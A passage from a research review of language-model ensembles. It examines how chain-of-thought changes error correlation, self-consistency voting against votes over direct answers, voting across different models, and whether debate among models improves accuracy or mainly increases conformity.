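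A higher correlation between models' errors isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose three models share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. On the rest, each makes a careless slip 12% of the time, independently of the others. If stating reasons halves the slips but doesn't correct the misconception, the error correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.61, because most of the remaining mistakes are shared. Accuracy when all three agree also rises, from 85.8% to 88.2%, and they agree on a wrong answer no more often than before. Correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to whether reasons help a group, and the shared-error floor (10% in this example), measured with and without reasons, would be a better one.

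Two studies directly measured how reasoning affects error correlation, with different results. Kohli gave the nine judges the same 1,000 items twice, once asking for a one-word answer and once for a chain of thought. With the chain of thought, the average error correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. The judges' errors do seem to have become more correlated, since the confidence intervals for the effective number of voters don't overlap, but this probably isn't the main reason the panel did worse. Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently. The published gaps between the simulated and real panels imply that the simulated panel was 94.0% accurate without a chain of thought and 91.5% accurate with one. Most of the real panel's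 2.8-point loss would therefore have occurred even with independent errors, which suggests that the individual judges became less accurate.

Li and Hai had models approve or reject factual claims, worked mathematics solutions, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The models first replied with one word, with hidden reasoning turned off. They then judged the same items after step-by-step checking, with hidden reasoning turned on where possible. Li and Hai estimated the *latent* correlation between the models' verdicts on items the models should have rejected. This measure treats each verdict as the result of applying a cut-off to an underlying score, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Kohli's or with c.

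For 11 models with downloadable weights, the estimated correlation fell on all four tasks. Part of the decrease could come from a change in which pairs of models gave verdicts varied enough to measure, so the table includes only pairs that could be measured both ways.

| Task | Change in latent correlation with reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | −0.19 | −0.40 to −0.07 |
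| Common misconceptions | −0.11 | −0.22 to −0.03 |
| Computer programs | −0.12 | −0.37 to +0.09 |
| Mathematics solutions | −0.08 | −0.28 to +0.13 |

The evidence for a fall is fairly good on the first two tasks and weak on the others. Repeated samples from a single model also became less alike on factual claims, though they were still more alike than samples from different models.

The two studies differ in their tasks, models and measures, so it isn't clear why their results point in opposite directions. One possible reason is that many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, whereas Li and Hai used items with known answers. On an ambiguous item, a chain of thought may lead several models to the same defensible reading, which counts as a shared error if most annotators read the item differently.

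Li and Hai's results for the eight leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are inconclusive. The estimated correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.84 on factual claims and from 0.78 to 0.76 on common misconceptions, but the test could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.21 and 0.25, respectively. On factual claims, only one pair of models could be measured both ways.

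## Does removing the reasons cost a vote more than it costs one model?

Removing the reasons probably lowers a vote's accuracy more than a single reply's when the votes are repeated samples of one model. In the closest test, two models solved grade-school word problems with and without a prompt for a chain of thought. Without the prompt, the drop in accuracy was larger for a vote of ten samples than for a single reply, by 19 percentage points for one model and 4 for the other. No known study removes the reasons from both a vote across different models and the single models in it. The difference may well be smaller for such a vote, because different models can correct one another even when they answer directly.

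### The closest thing to the full experiment

Wang and Zhou (2024) tested Mistral-7B and Google's PaLM-2 Large on GSM8K in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*. The single reply is the *greedy* one, which a model produces by always taking the most probable next token.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | No chain-of-thought prompt | With the prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one reply | 9.9% | 17.5% | +7.6 points |
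| Mistral-7B, vote of ten | 12.9% | 39.4% | +26.5 points |
| PaLM-2 Large, one reply | 34.8% | 75.1% | +40.3 points |
| PaLM-2 Large, vote of ten | 40.6% | 85.3% | +44.7 points |

The interaction is +18.9 points for Mistral and +4.4 for PaLM-2. If the four accuracies used to calculate each interaction were measured on the full test set of 1,319 questions, and are treated as independent, the standard errors are about 2.1 points for Mistral and 2.4 for PaLM-2. Mistral's interaction is then far too large to be due to chance. PaLM-2's is less than two standard errors from zero, although the true standard error is usually smaller when the same questions are used throughout.

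The prompt also helped the vote more than it helped one reply when measured by the odds of a right answer, a useful check because percentage points can mislead when the starting levels differ this much. It multiplied Mistral's odds by 1.9 for one reply and by 4.4 for the vote. For PaLM-2, it multiplied the odds by 5.7 for one reply and by 8.5 for the vote.

Removing the prompt may not have removed all the reasons. The models saw only the question and a cue to answer, and they weren't told not to show their working. Comparing a greedy reply with a vote also changes how the models generate text, since a greedy reply involves no randomness and a vote needs random samples. Without the prompt, one randomly drawn Mistral reply scored between 4.9% and 7.5%, depending on the sampling method. Voting therefore made up for the accuracy lost to random sampling and then added 3 points.

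### Why a vote on direct answers adds so little

When a model answers directly, its greedy reply is usually the answer it gives the highest probability. Random samples produce each answer about as often as its probability implies, so in a large enough sample the most probable answer is also the most common. *Best-of-∞* (2025) describes majority voting as sampling from a model's distribution of answers, and studies the limit that the vote approaches as the number of samples grows. A large vote on direct answers therefore usually gives the same answer as the greedy reply.

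With a chain of thought, the same answer can come at the end of many different rationales. For a question q, an answer a and a rationale r, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the rationales:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Here P(r | q) is the chance that the model writes that rationale, and P(a | q, r) is the chance that it then gives that answer. A large vote picks the answer with the highest total. A greedy reply follows roughly the most probable path, which may lead to a different answer.

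In an example from Wang and colleagues' self-consistency paper, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled reasoning paths reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. The probabilities below and the last two paths are invented.

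| Working | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60 − 20 | 40 | 30% |
| 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 | 25% |
| 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 | 25 | 20% |
| 60 − 15 | 45 | 15% |
| 20 + 15 | 35 | 10% |

The most probable path gives 40, but the two paths to 25 have a combined probability of 45%, so 25 wins a large vote. With 40 samples, it would win about 85% of the time. Now suppose the same model, answering directly, gives 40 with a probability of 55% and 25 with a probability of 30%. More samples would then make 40, the wrong answer, more likely to win.

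Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 for the total price of 16 glasses when one glass costs $5 but every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct total is $64, but the model's greedy reply was $60. They then made the model start its reply with each of its ten most likely first tokens in turn. Most replies still gave an answer directly, and $60 was still the most common answer. One reply worked through the prices and reached $64, but a vote would have discarded it.

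Weighting the ten answers by the model's confidence worked better than ordinary voting. Confidence here is the margin by which each token of the final answer was more probable than the next most likely token. Without any prompt, this weighting raised accuracy from 12.9% to 25.1% for Mistral and from 40.6% to 63.2% for PaLM-2. On the first 100 questions, 88% of the replies with the widest margin contained a chain of thought. Varying the opening words therefore helped mainly by producing replies that included reasoning.

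### A stricter test with arithmetic

In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 70B to evaluate arithmetic expressions without showing its work. To exclude any replies that showed work anyway, they kept only those that consisted of a single whole number. A vote of 50 such replies was no more accurate than a single reply, but voting raised accuracy when they let the model show its work.

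The interaction is therefore positive in this test too, but its size is unknown because the two conditions used problems of different difficulty. The model's accuracy fell below 50% on expressions with more than two operations when it answered without showing its working, but stayed above 50% on expressions with more than twelve when it showed it.

The paper's theory helps explain why 50 direct answers were no better than one. As the number of samples grows, the vote becomes right on every question where the right answer is more common than the most common wrong answer, and wrong on every question where it is less common. The other wrong answers affect only how many samples this takes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 12% of the time, the most common wrong answer 8% of the time, and scatters the rest of its replies over many different numbers. A single reply is usually wrong, but a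 very large vote is right. If the two percentages are swapped, a very large vote is wrong.

Voting thus pushes accuracy on each question towards 100% or 0%, and the average improves only if the gains outweigh the losses. On arithmetic questions answered directly, the gains and losses seem to have cancelled out. A rationale can change the result of a vote by making the right answer more common than the tempting wrong one, even if the right answer remains uncommon.

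Direct answers were still more likely to be correct when more of them agreed. As Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues required more of the 50 replies to match, the accuracy of the agreed answers rose from 61% to 88% on multiplication and from 48% to 65% on expressions with several operations. Someone who only wants to know which answers to trust can therefore get some of the benefit of repeated sampling without rationales.

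### Three of the four measurements

Older studies usually measured the accuracy of a direct answer, one chain of thought and a vote over many chains, but not of a vote over direct answers. The interaction is the gain from voting with rationales minus the gain from voting without them. If voting on direct answers does no harm, the interaction can't be larger than the gain from voting with rationales, which these studies measured.

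In the best-known result, from the 2022 paper that introduced self-consistency, Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with one greedy chain of thought to 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled chains, a gain of 17.9 points. The same model scored 17.9% when it answered directly. Removing the reasons would therefore have lowered the vote's accuracy more than the single model's, unless voting on direct answers also gained at least 17.9 points, which would have doubled the model's accuracy. That is unlikely, because voting on direct answers gained only 3.0 and 5.8 points in Wang and Zhou's tests.

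The self-consistency paper also includes a test in which the reasons were cut down instead of removed. LaMDA-137B, an earlier Google model, solved the GSM8K problems either with a full written rationale or with equations alone:

| LaMDA-137B on GSM8K | Equations only | Full rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 5.0% | 17.1% | +12.1 points |
| Vote of 40 | 6.5% | 27.7% | +21.2 points |

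Cutting the rationale down to equations lowered the vote's accuracy by 9.1 points more than it lowered a single reply's. Wang and colleagues explain that equations are much shorter and leave less room for the samples to differ. Another possible reason is that the model was so rarely right with equations alone that the vote included few correct answers.

### When one rationale hurts and forty help

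The same researchers then asked whether rationales could help with ordinary language tasks, on which a single chain of thought often lowers accuracy. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) compared one direct answer, one greedy rationale and several kinds of vote over 40 rationales. The table shows some of their results for PaLM-540B, with self-consistency as the voting method.

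| Task | Direct answer | One rationale | Vote over 40 rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| The same, on other texts (RTE) | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 89.7% | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 82.7% | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| Is a film review positive or negative? (SST-2) | 94.6% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
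| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 84.1% | 75.6% | 78.9% |

On the first three tasks, giving one rationale before answering lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but a vote over 40 answers with rationales was slightly more accurate than one direct answer. The paper presents such votes as a reliable way to benefit from rationales, but it doesn't test a vote over direct answers. On e-SNLI, the vote with rationales beat the single direct answer by 2.6 points. If a vote over direct answers would have gained more than that, the rationales lowered the vote's accuracy too.

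The last three tasks show that reasons can lower accuracy even when the interaction is positive. A vote over 40 rationales still scored 3 to 5 points below one direct answer, so removing the rationales would probably have improved both the single reply and the vote. It would have improved the single reply more, as long as voting on direct answers gained less than voting on rationales did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many of these questions and answers in training, so that having to explain its answers made it less accurate.

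They also tested whether a vote gains more from varying the prompt or from sampling the rationales. Shuffling the solved examples in the prompt 40 times and voting over the greedy rationales gave 59.6% on GSM8K, not much above the 56.5% for one rationale. Shuffling the examples and also sampling the rationales gave 75.4%. Sampling with a fixed prompt gave 74.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from sampling different rationales.

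Sampling can't correct a mistake that the prompt encourages. In the WiC task, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 65.5% with a direct answer, 55.5% with one rationale and 55.6% with a vote over 40 sampled rationales. When the researchers replaced all the handwritten rationales in the prompt with varied ones written by the model, the vote reached 67.6%. The original examples had probably biased all 40 samples in the same way.

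### Voting on questions of knowledge

A single chain of thought helps mainly with calculation, so the same might be true of self-consistency. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?* by dividing the 57 subjects of MMLU into those that need symbolic reasoning, such as mathematics and physics, and those that mostly need recall, such as history and anatomy.

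| Model and type of subject | Direct answer | One chain of thought | Vote over 20 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 75.5% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o, recall | 85.6% | 87.1% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning | 66.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, recall | 77.2% | 80.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | 77.0% | 82.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, recall | 80.7% | 79.3% | 81.7% |

The vote over 20 chains beat one chain in every row, and all six differences are statistically significant, so self-consistency does improve recall over a single chain of thought. It is less clear that the rationales are responsible, because this study too has no vote over direct answers. For Qwen2.5-32B on recall, one chain was 1.4 points less accurate than the direct answer, a vote over five chains was still below it, and a vote over 20 was 1.0 point above it. If a vote over 20 direct answers would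 also have gained a point, the rationales contributed nothing to that gain.

Sampling several rationales can help even with a fact that the model either knows or doesn't. Hoshino and colleagues give the example of a question about the stage of planning at which an organisation analyses its situation. One chain argued that the analysis belongs to defining the programme, the expected answer, and another argued just as plausibly that it belongs to planning the programme. If the model reaches the right answer more often than any one wrong answer, a vote corrects some of the chance errors. The share of samples that backed the winning answer also correlated moderately with whether it was right (0.42 on recall and 0.46 on reasoning).

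These figures also suggest that the interaction is smaller for newer models. Voting over chains added between 0.9 and 4.5 points, so the interaction was at most that large unless voting on direct answers would have lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, voting had added 17.9 points for PaLM-540B but added only 0.2 for GPT-4o. A single GPT-4o chain was already right 84.2% of the time, and the model probably repeated many of the remaining errors in every sample. Some of those errors may have been failures to extract the answer from the output, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored higher on the same questions.

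The cost of voting doesn't shrink in the same way. Hoshino and colleagues point out that five chains cost about five times as much as one, for a gain of 0.73 points on recall with GPT-4o.

### Why different models are a different case

The argument about repeated samples depends on every direct answer coming from the same distribution. Different models have different distributions, so their first choices can differ even without written reasoning. If three models answer the bike question directly with 40, 25 and 25, the vote is right although one model is wrong. On a question with two options, three independent models that are each right 60% of the time would reach 64.8% by majority vote. A large vote over direct answers from one model would stay at about 60% if its first choice is right 60% of the time.

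Voting across different models therefore still improves accuracy when the models answer without giving reasons. The interaction is the gain from voting with rationales minus this gain from voting on direct answers, which is close to zero for repeated samples of one model. Other things being equal, the interaction is therefore smaller for different models than for repeated samples, and it could be negative. It also depends on whether writing reasons makes the models' mistakes more or less alike, and the two studies that measured this disagree.

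There is some evidence that voting across models improves accuracy even when the models don't state reasons. In PRIMEAPE, a vote of five judges that gave only verdicts scored 2.5 points above their individual average, although at least one of the five reasons in private. Kohli measured a panel of nine judges with and without a chain of thought, but we would also need the change in the judges' average individual accuracy to tell whether removing the chain of thought lowers the panel's accuracy more than a single judge's.

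Most other studies of votes across models used a chain of thought throughout. An appendix to the self-consistency paper combines three models on GSM8K. PaLM-540B scored 56.5% alone, LaMDA-137B 17.1% and an early GPT-3 model 14.6%. A vote of all three scored 33.3%, about 4 points above their average and 23 below PaLM alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker models reduce the accuracy of a stronger one.

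They also report that PaLM and LaMDA together scored 36.9%, but we can't learn anything about voting from that result because, with only two voters, every disagreement is a tie. If the program broke ties at random, as the averaging over ten runs suggests, the expected accuracy is the average of the two models' accuracies, or 36.8%.

Newer models can have the same problem. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote of twelve models on medical questions was right 88.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 88.3% of the time. The best possible committee, picked with hindsight, reached only 89.4%. Whether a vote appears to help thus depends on whether it is compared with the average member or the best one. A study of whether removing reasons hurts a vote more than a single model has to use the same comparison with and without reasons.

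### Using the reasons to choose among answers

A majority vote uses only the models' answers, but some systems also use their rationales to decide which answer to accept. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, built one for three small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. Each model wrote a chain of thought and an answer. A separate program, trained on questions with known answers, then predicted which model was most likely to be right. It used measures such as the similarity of the replies, each model's stated confidence and its accuracy on earlier questions. It also used Mistral's ratings of the coherence, consistency and completeness of each chain of thought.

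Removing the reasoning-quality scores lowered the program's average accuracy from 59.1% to 57.0%, a loss of 2.1 points, or about 17 of the 800 test questions. Removing the measures of similarity between replies lowered accuracy more, by 5.1 points.

This test measures how much one set of grades for the reasoning adds to the other information the program uses, not the effect of removing the reasons. All three models still wrote their chains of thought, so their answers stayed the same. The program also kept other information from the chains, because it measured the similarity and length of replies that included them. If the models had answered directly, their three answers would probably have been worse to begin with, at least on the mathematics questions.

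Kallem also did not test the single models without reasons, so the study has only one side of the comparison. With chains of thought, a plain majority vote scored 52.2%, compared with 45.0% for a model picked at random and 55.6% for the best model on each set of questions. The paper's details call for some caution, because in two worked examples Kallem describes a pair of models as the minority, which is impossible when there are only three.

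*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a larger effect from showing reasons to a combining model. Its system takes several forecasts of related events, along with the reasoning behind each, and revises them to be consistent with one another. The full system improved accuracy by 9.32%, compared with 2.67% without the reasoning. Here too, only the combining model lost access to the reasoning, and the forecasts had already benefited from whatever reasoning produced them.

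Combining models' reasoning isn't always more accurate than counting their answers. The method in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) breaks different models' reasoning into steps, merges the steps that match, and looks for the line of reasoning with the most support. It was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a majority vote. When a smaller model extracted the steps, accuracy fell to 68.3%, slightly below the vote.

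## What happens when models read each other's reasons before they agree?

Reading each other's reasons makes models more likely to change their answers. In the best-controlled test, it increased their chance of adopting a right answer about as much as their chance of adopting a wrong one. A majority vote after that discussion was no more accurate than a vote after each model had reconsidered alone. Discussion has improved accuracy in some groups of different models, but copies of one model have usually gained nothing or become less accurate.

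### One round of discussion, step by step

In a discussion, a rationale can persuade other models as well as help the one that writes it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used a common procedure, which would work like this on the apples problem:

1. Three models each answer the question and explain their reasoning. Two reach 9 and the third says 27.
2. A program gives each model the question again, along with its own reply and the other two. It asks the model to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer.
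3. The program repeats the second step with the new replies.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

The model that answered 27 might correct its mistake just because the program prompted it again, or it might switch because the other two outnumber it. It might also read "23 − 20 = 3" and find the step it left out. Comparing the group's accuracy before and after the discussion doesn't separate these effects.

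An experimenter can separate these effects by running the second step in three ways. The models can reconsider alone, see only the others' answers, or see the answers with the reasons. The difference between the last two is the effect of reading the reasons.

### Seeing the answers and reading the reasons

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three versions on the same questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,048 of them. On 1,040 of those, each copy then answered again in all three ways, starting each time from its own first answer.

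| | Average accuracy of one copy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all 4,900 questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| After reconsidering alone | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| After seeing the others' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| After seeing answers and reasons | 45.87% | 77.35% |

The vote became 1.1 points more accurate when the copies reconsidered alone, and full discussion produced no further net gain. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens. The confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.6, so discussion could still have a small effect in either direction.

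Full discussion raised the copies' average accuracy on the disputed questions by 3.7 points over reconsidering alone, or about 0.8 points across all 4,900 questions. This gain doesn't necessarily improve the vote. If four copies are right and the fifth joins them, average accuracy rises but the majority answer stays the same.

Reading the reasons accounted for little of this. Compared with seeing only the answers, it raised the copies' average accuracy on the disputed questions by 1.4 points and the vote's accuracy by 0.2 points (about eight questions).

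Hao and colleagues also measured how often a copy adopted another's answer, after adjusting for how many of the others already agreed with it.

| What the copies saw | Right copies that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong copies that adopted a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Answers and reasons | 32.1% | 40.4% |

(The last column covers only cases in which at least one other copy was right.)

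The copies adopted right answers more readily than wrong ones, even when they saw no reasons for them. Adding the reasons raised the adoption rates for both right and wrong answers by 7 to 8 points, so it made the copies easier to persuade but no better at choosing which answers to adopt.

In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers, but switched to another copy's answer after reading the reasons. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. Average accuracy was still higher with reasons than without them, so reasons must have helped in other cases, perhaps by exposing a weak argument for an answer that a copy would otherwise have accepted.

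The control in which each copy reconsiders alone is important because models often change their answers without outside influence, and an experimenter could otherwise mistake those changes for persuasion. The GPT-4o copies changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they reconsidered alone. In smaller tests on the same benchmark, the figure was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

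The test covers only one round of discussion among identical models. A second experiment, which also had an answers-only version, used different models and gave a more favourable result. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) asked small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to estimate from a photograph how many plastic disks were in a jar. In the answers-only version, each model saw the other two estimates and revised its own once. In the other version, the three models exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a number.

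Both versions reduced the error, and conversation reduced it more. The average of three independent estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the number the models agreed on was off by a factor of about 2.5. Conversation also gave the models more chances to adjust their estimates. Messages averaged only seven words, so they can't have contained much reasoning. The result supports conversation over a single exchange of numbers, but it doesn't show whether stating reasons made the difference.

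### Three models settle prediction markets

Traders on a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so someone has to decide afterwards whether it did. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave this task to DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model. It isn't clear which OpenAI model Kota used, because it is GPT-5 nano in the methods section but GPT-4o in the results tables. All three models received the same search results for each of 1,189 questions.

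When the models read each other's answers and reasons before a second vote, the group was right 76.11% of the time. In a separate run where the models voted independently, the group scored 82.93% by unweighted majority and 83.43% when Kota weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence. The best single model, DeepSeek, scored 82.42%, about 12 questions fewer than the weighted vote.

Kota attributes the loss to persuasion by confident models that were wrong. The OpenAI model's revisions fit this account, since it changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and only 16 wrong answers to right ones. But the three models together revised only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two right answers.

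These revisions are too few to explain the whole gap. On the 1,170 questions that Kota used to compare the two systems, the group that held a discussion got 80 fewer right. Even if every harmful revision had turned a right group answer wrong and no helpful revision had done the reverse, the revisions would explain only 45 of the 80.

Most of the loss came before the models read anything. Undoing each model's revisions gives its accuracy at the start of the discussion:

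| Model | Working independently | In the discussion run, before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82.3% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2% | 76.2% | 76.4% |

The first round of the discussion used a different prompt from independent voting, although Kota describes the two as identical. The discussion prompt included instructions to give detailed step-by-step reasoning and to use only the evidence provided. That wording may have caused the drop, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

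The second-round prompt also told the models to change their answers only if they found a concrete error in their own analysis. This instruction probably explains why they revised so little, and it makes the study weak evidence about how models behave when they are free to persuade one another.

When models agreed only after reading each other's reasons, their shared answer was not very reliable. This happened on 58 questions, and the answer was right 56.9% of the time, little better than the group's 52.7% accuracy on the 129 questions where the models never agreed. When the models voted independently, they were unanimous on 82% of the questions and right on 88.3% of those. The 58 questions were harder than most, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that reading reasons made the models worse, but agreement after a discussion is still weaker evidence of a right answer than independent agreement.

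### Choosing a fair comparison

The choice of comparison often affects whether discussion appears to help. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model work on each problem for three rounds. In the discussion version, each copy read the answers and shortened rationales of the other nine before revising. In one control, each copy saw only its own earlier answer. In another, it read rationales for unrelated problems. All three versions ended with a vote.

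| | One reply | Discussion | Unrelated rationales | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Hard** (word problems with awkward numbers) | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| **MMLU-Hard** (five difficult subjects) | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
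| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Discussion more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard compared with one reply, but ten copies that revised their answers alone did better. Discussion scored below revising alone in all six rows, by 1.7 to 27.6 points. For Llama, the gaps were small enough to be due to chance, and only Qwen's GSM-Hard result comes from more than 100 problems.

Persuasion probably explains only part of Ministral's 27.6-point loss on GSM-Hard. Each reply was limited to 350 tokens and gave its rationale before its answer, so many replies after discussion may have been cut off before reaching an answer. If the published token counts cover the ten replies of the last round, as the prompt lengths suggest, replies averaged about 338 tokens after discussion and 253 after revising alone. On MMLU-Hard, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral lost only 3.3 points.

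A group can also gain from discussion and still do worse than its best member. When Wynn and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, discussion raised the group's accuracy on MMLU from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found the same limit in three of their four tasks, where the best model's independent answers were more accurate than the group's. Google's model was best at counting disks and at forecasting World Cup results, while Anthropic's was best at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted. Because the best model varied by task, discussion may still be useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model to trust.

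### Identical and different models

Copies of one model gain less from discussion, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In the disk-counting and paper-review tasks, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also ran discussions among three copies of each model. Groups of different models became more accurate than the average of their members' first answers, but none of the groups of copies improved significantly. The copies had just as many chances to revise, so those chances alone probably don't explain the mixed groups' gain.

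Mixed groups also beat their members' average first answers on the other two tasks. When the models looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, their agreed ratings were more accurate in 19 of 25 cases of sabotage. Their forecasts of World Cup results were more accurate after discussion for 31 of 44 events. Neither task had a control in which the models reconsidered alone.

Mixing models doesn't reliably help when their abilities are very unequal. Wynn and colleagues compared the majority vote before and after discussion for ten groups of three. The table shows how discussion changed accuracy, in percentage points, for six of those groups.

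| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

The largest gain and the largest loss both came from mixed groups. In the group with the largest loss, two copies of Mistral, the weakest model, outnumbered a stronger one. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each result comes from five samples of 100 questions.

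Whether discussion helps also seems to depend on the task. All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, but six gained on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Kota suggests that discussion works better when models can check an argument step by step, as they can in arithmetic, than when they must interpret ambiguous evidence. Wynn and colleagues' results fit that idea, but Bertalanič and Fortuna found no benefit from discussion on harder arithmetic.

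An experiment with judges gives more support to mixed groups. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about an unfamiliar technology. The judges, a panel of weaker models, read the debate, chose the statement they thought was true, discussed their choices and answered again. To make the judges disagree, the researchers told some to hold a true general belief about the topic and the others to hold a false one.

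Discussion raised the accuracy of judges in seven-judge panels that mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The judges in the mixed panels also played different characters, with different ages and backgrounds, so the gain may not come from the mix of models alone.

Identical models can still benefit from combining their findings when each may notice something the others missed. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the faulty steps in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, first listed the faults separately. They then either discussed their lists or gave them to a judge to merge. Both methods beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone, by as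 much as 12 points on a score that rewards finding faulty steps and penalizes flagging sound ones.

On this task, models often fail by overlooking a fault, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the faulty steps. Combining the models' lists can add missed faults without any model having to give up an answer. A judge could merge the lists, so the benefit doesn't depend on discussion.

### When the group has to agree

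In Carro and colleagues' panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% before discussion to 44.0% after. Both figures are close to 50% because half the panels were designed to have a majority with the false belief. When the majority held the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The averages imply that it rose only from about 5% to 6% in the other panels.

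Judges in the minority changed their answers much more often when the panel had to agree. With that requirement, 53.8% of them changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 5.1% of judges in the majority. Without it, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%.

These results are hard to generalise because the judges were told to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a wrong answer may have been following the first instruction without weighing the arguments.

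Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also told their models to reach a consensus, and almost every group did. On average, the groups of different models became more accurate, while the groups of copies showed no significant gain, so the mix of models may explain the contrast. The form of the answer may also matter, because models that disagree about a number or a rating can settle on a value in between, whereas with only two possible answers, some models must switch to the opposite answer for the group to agree.

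### Do models follow the argument or the majority?

If models change their answers because of good arguments, several that are wrong should sometimes switch to the right answer even when only one model gives reasons for it. If they change their answers to match the majority, their final answers should depend more on how many models gave each answer than on which answer is right.

How often a model is right depends on how many other models give it the right answer. Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of four other copies of GPT-4o did so. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when none of them gave it the right answer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One right answer among three wrong ones had only a small effect. Following a majority can be reasonable, because agreement among models is evidence that an answer is right.

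GPT-4o also adopted right answers more readily than wrong ones, even after adjustment for how many supported each answer. It did so even when no reasons were given, so arguments can't be the only cause. Perhaps a model sometimes recognises a right answer that it didn't find by itself.

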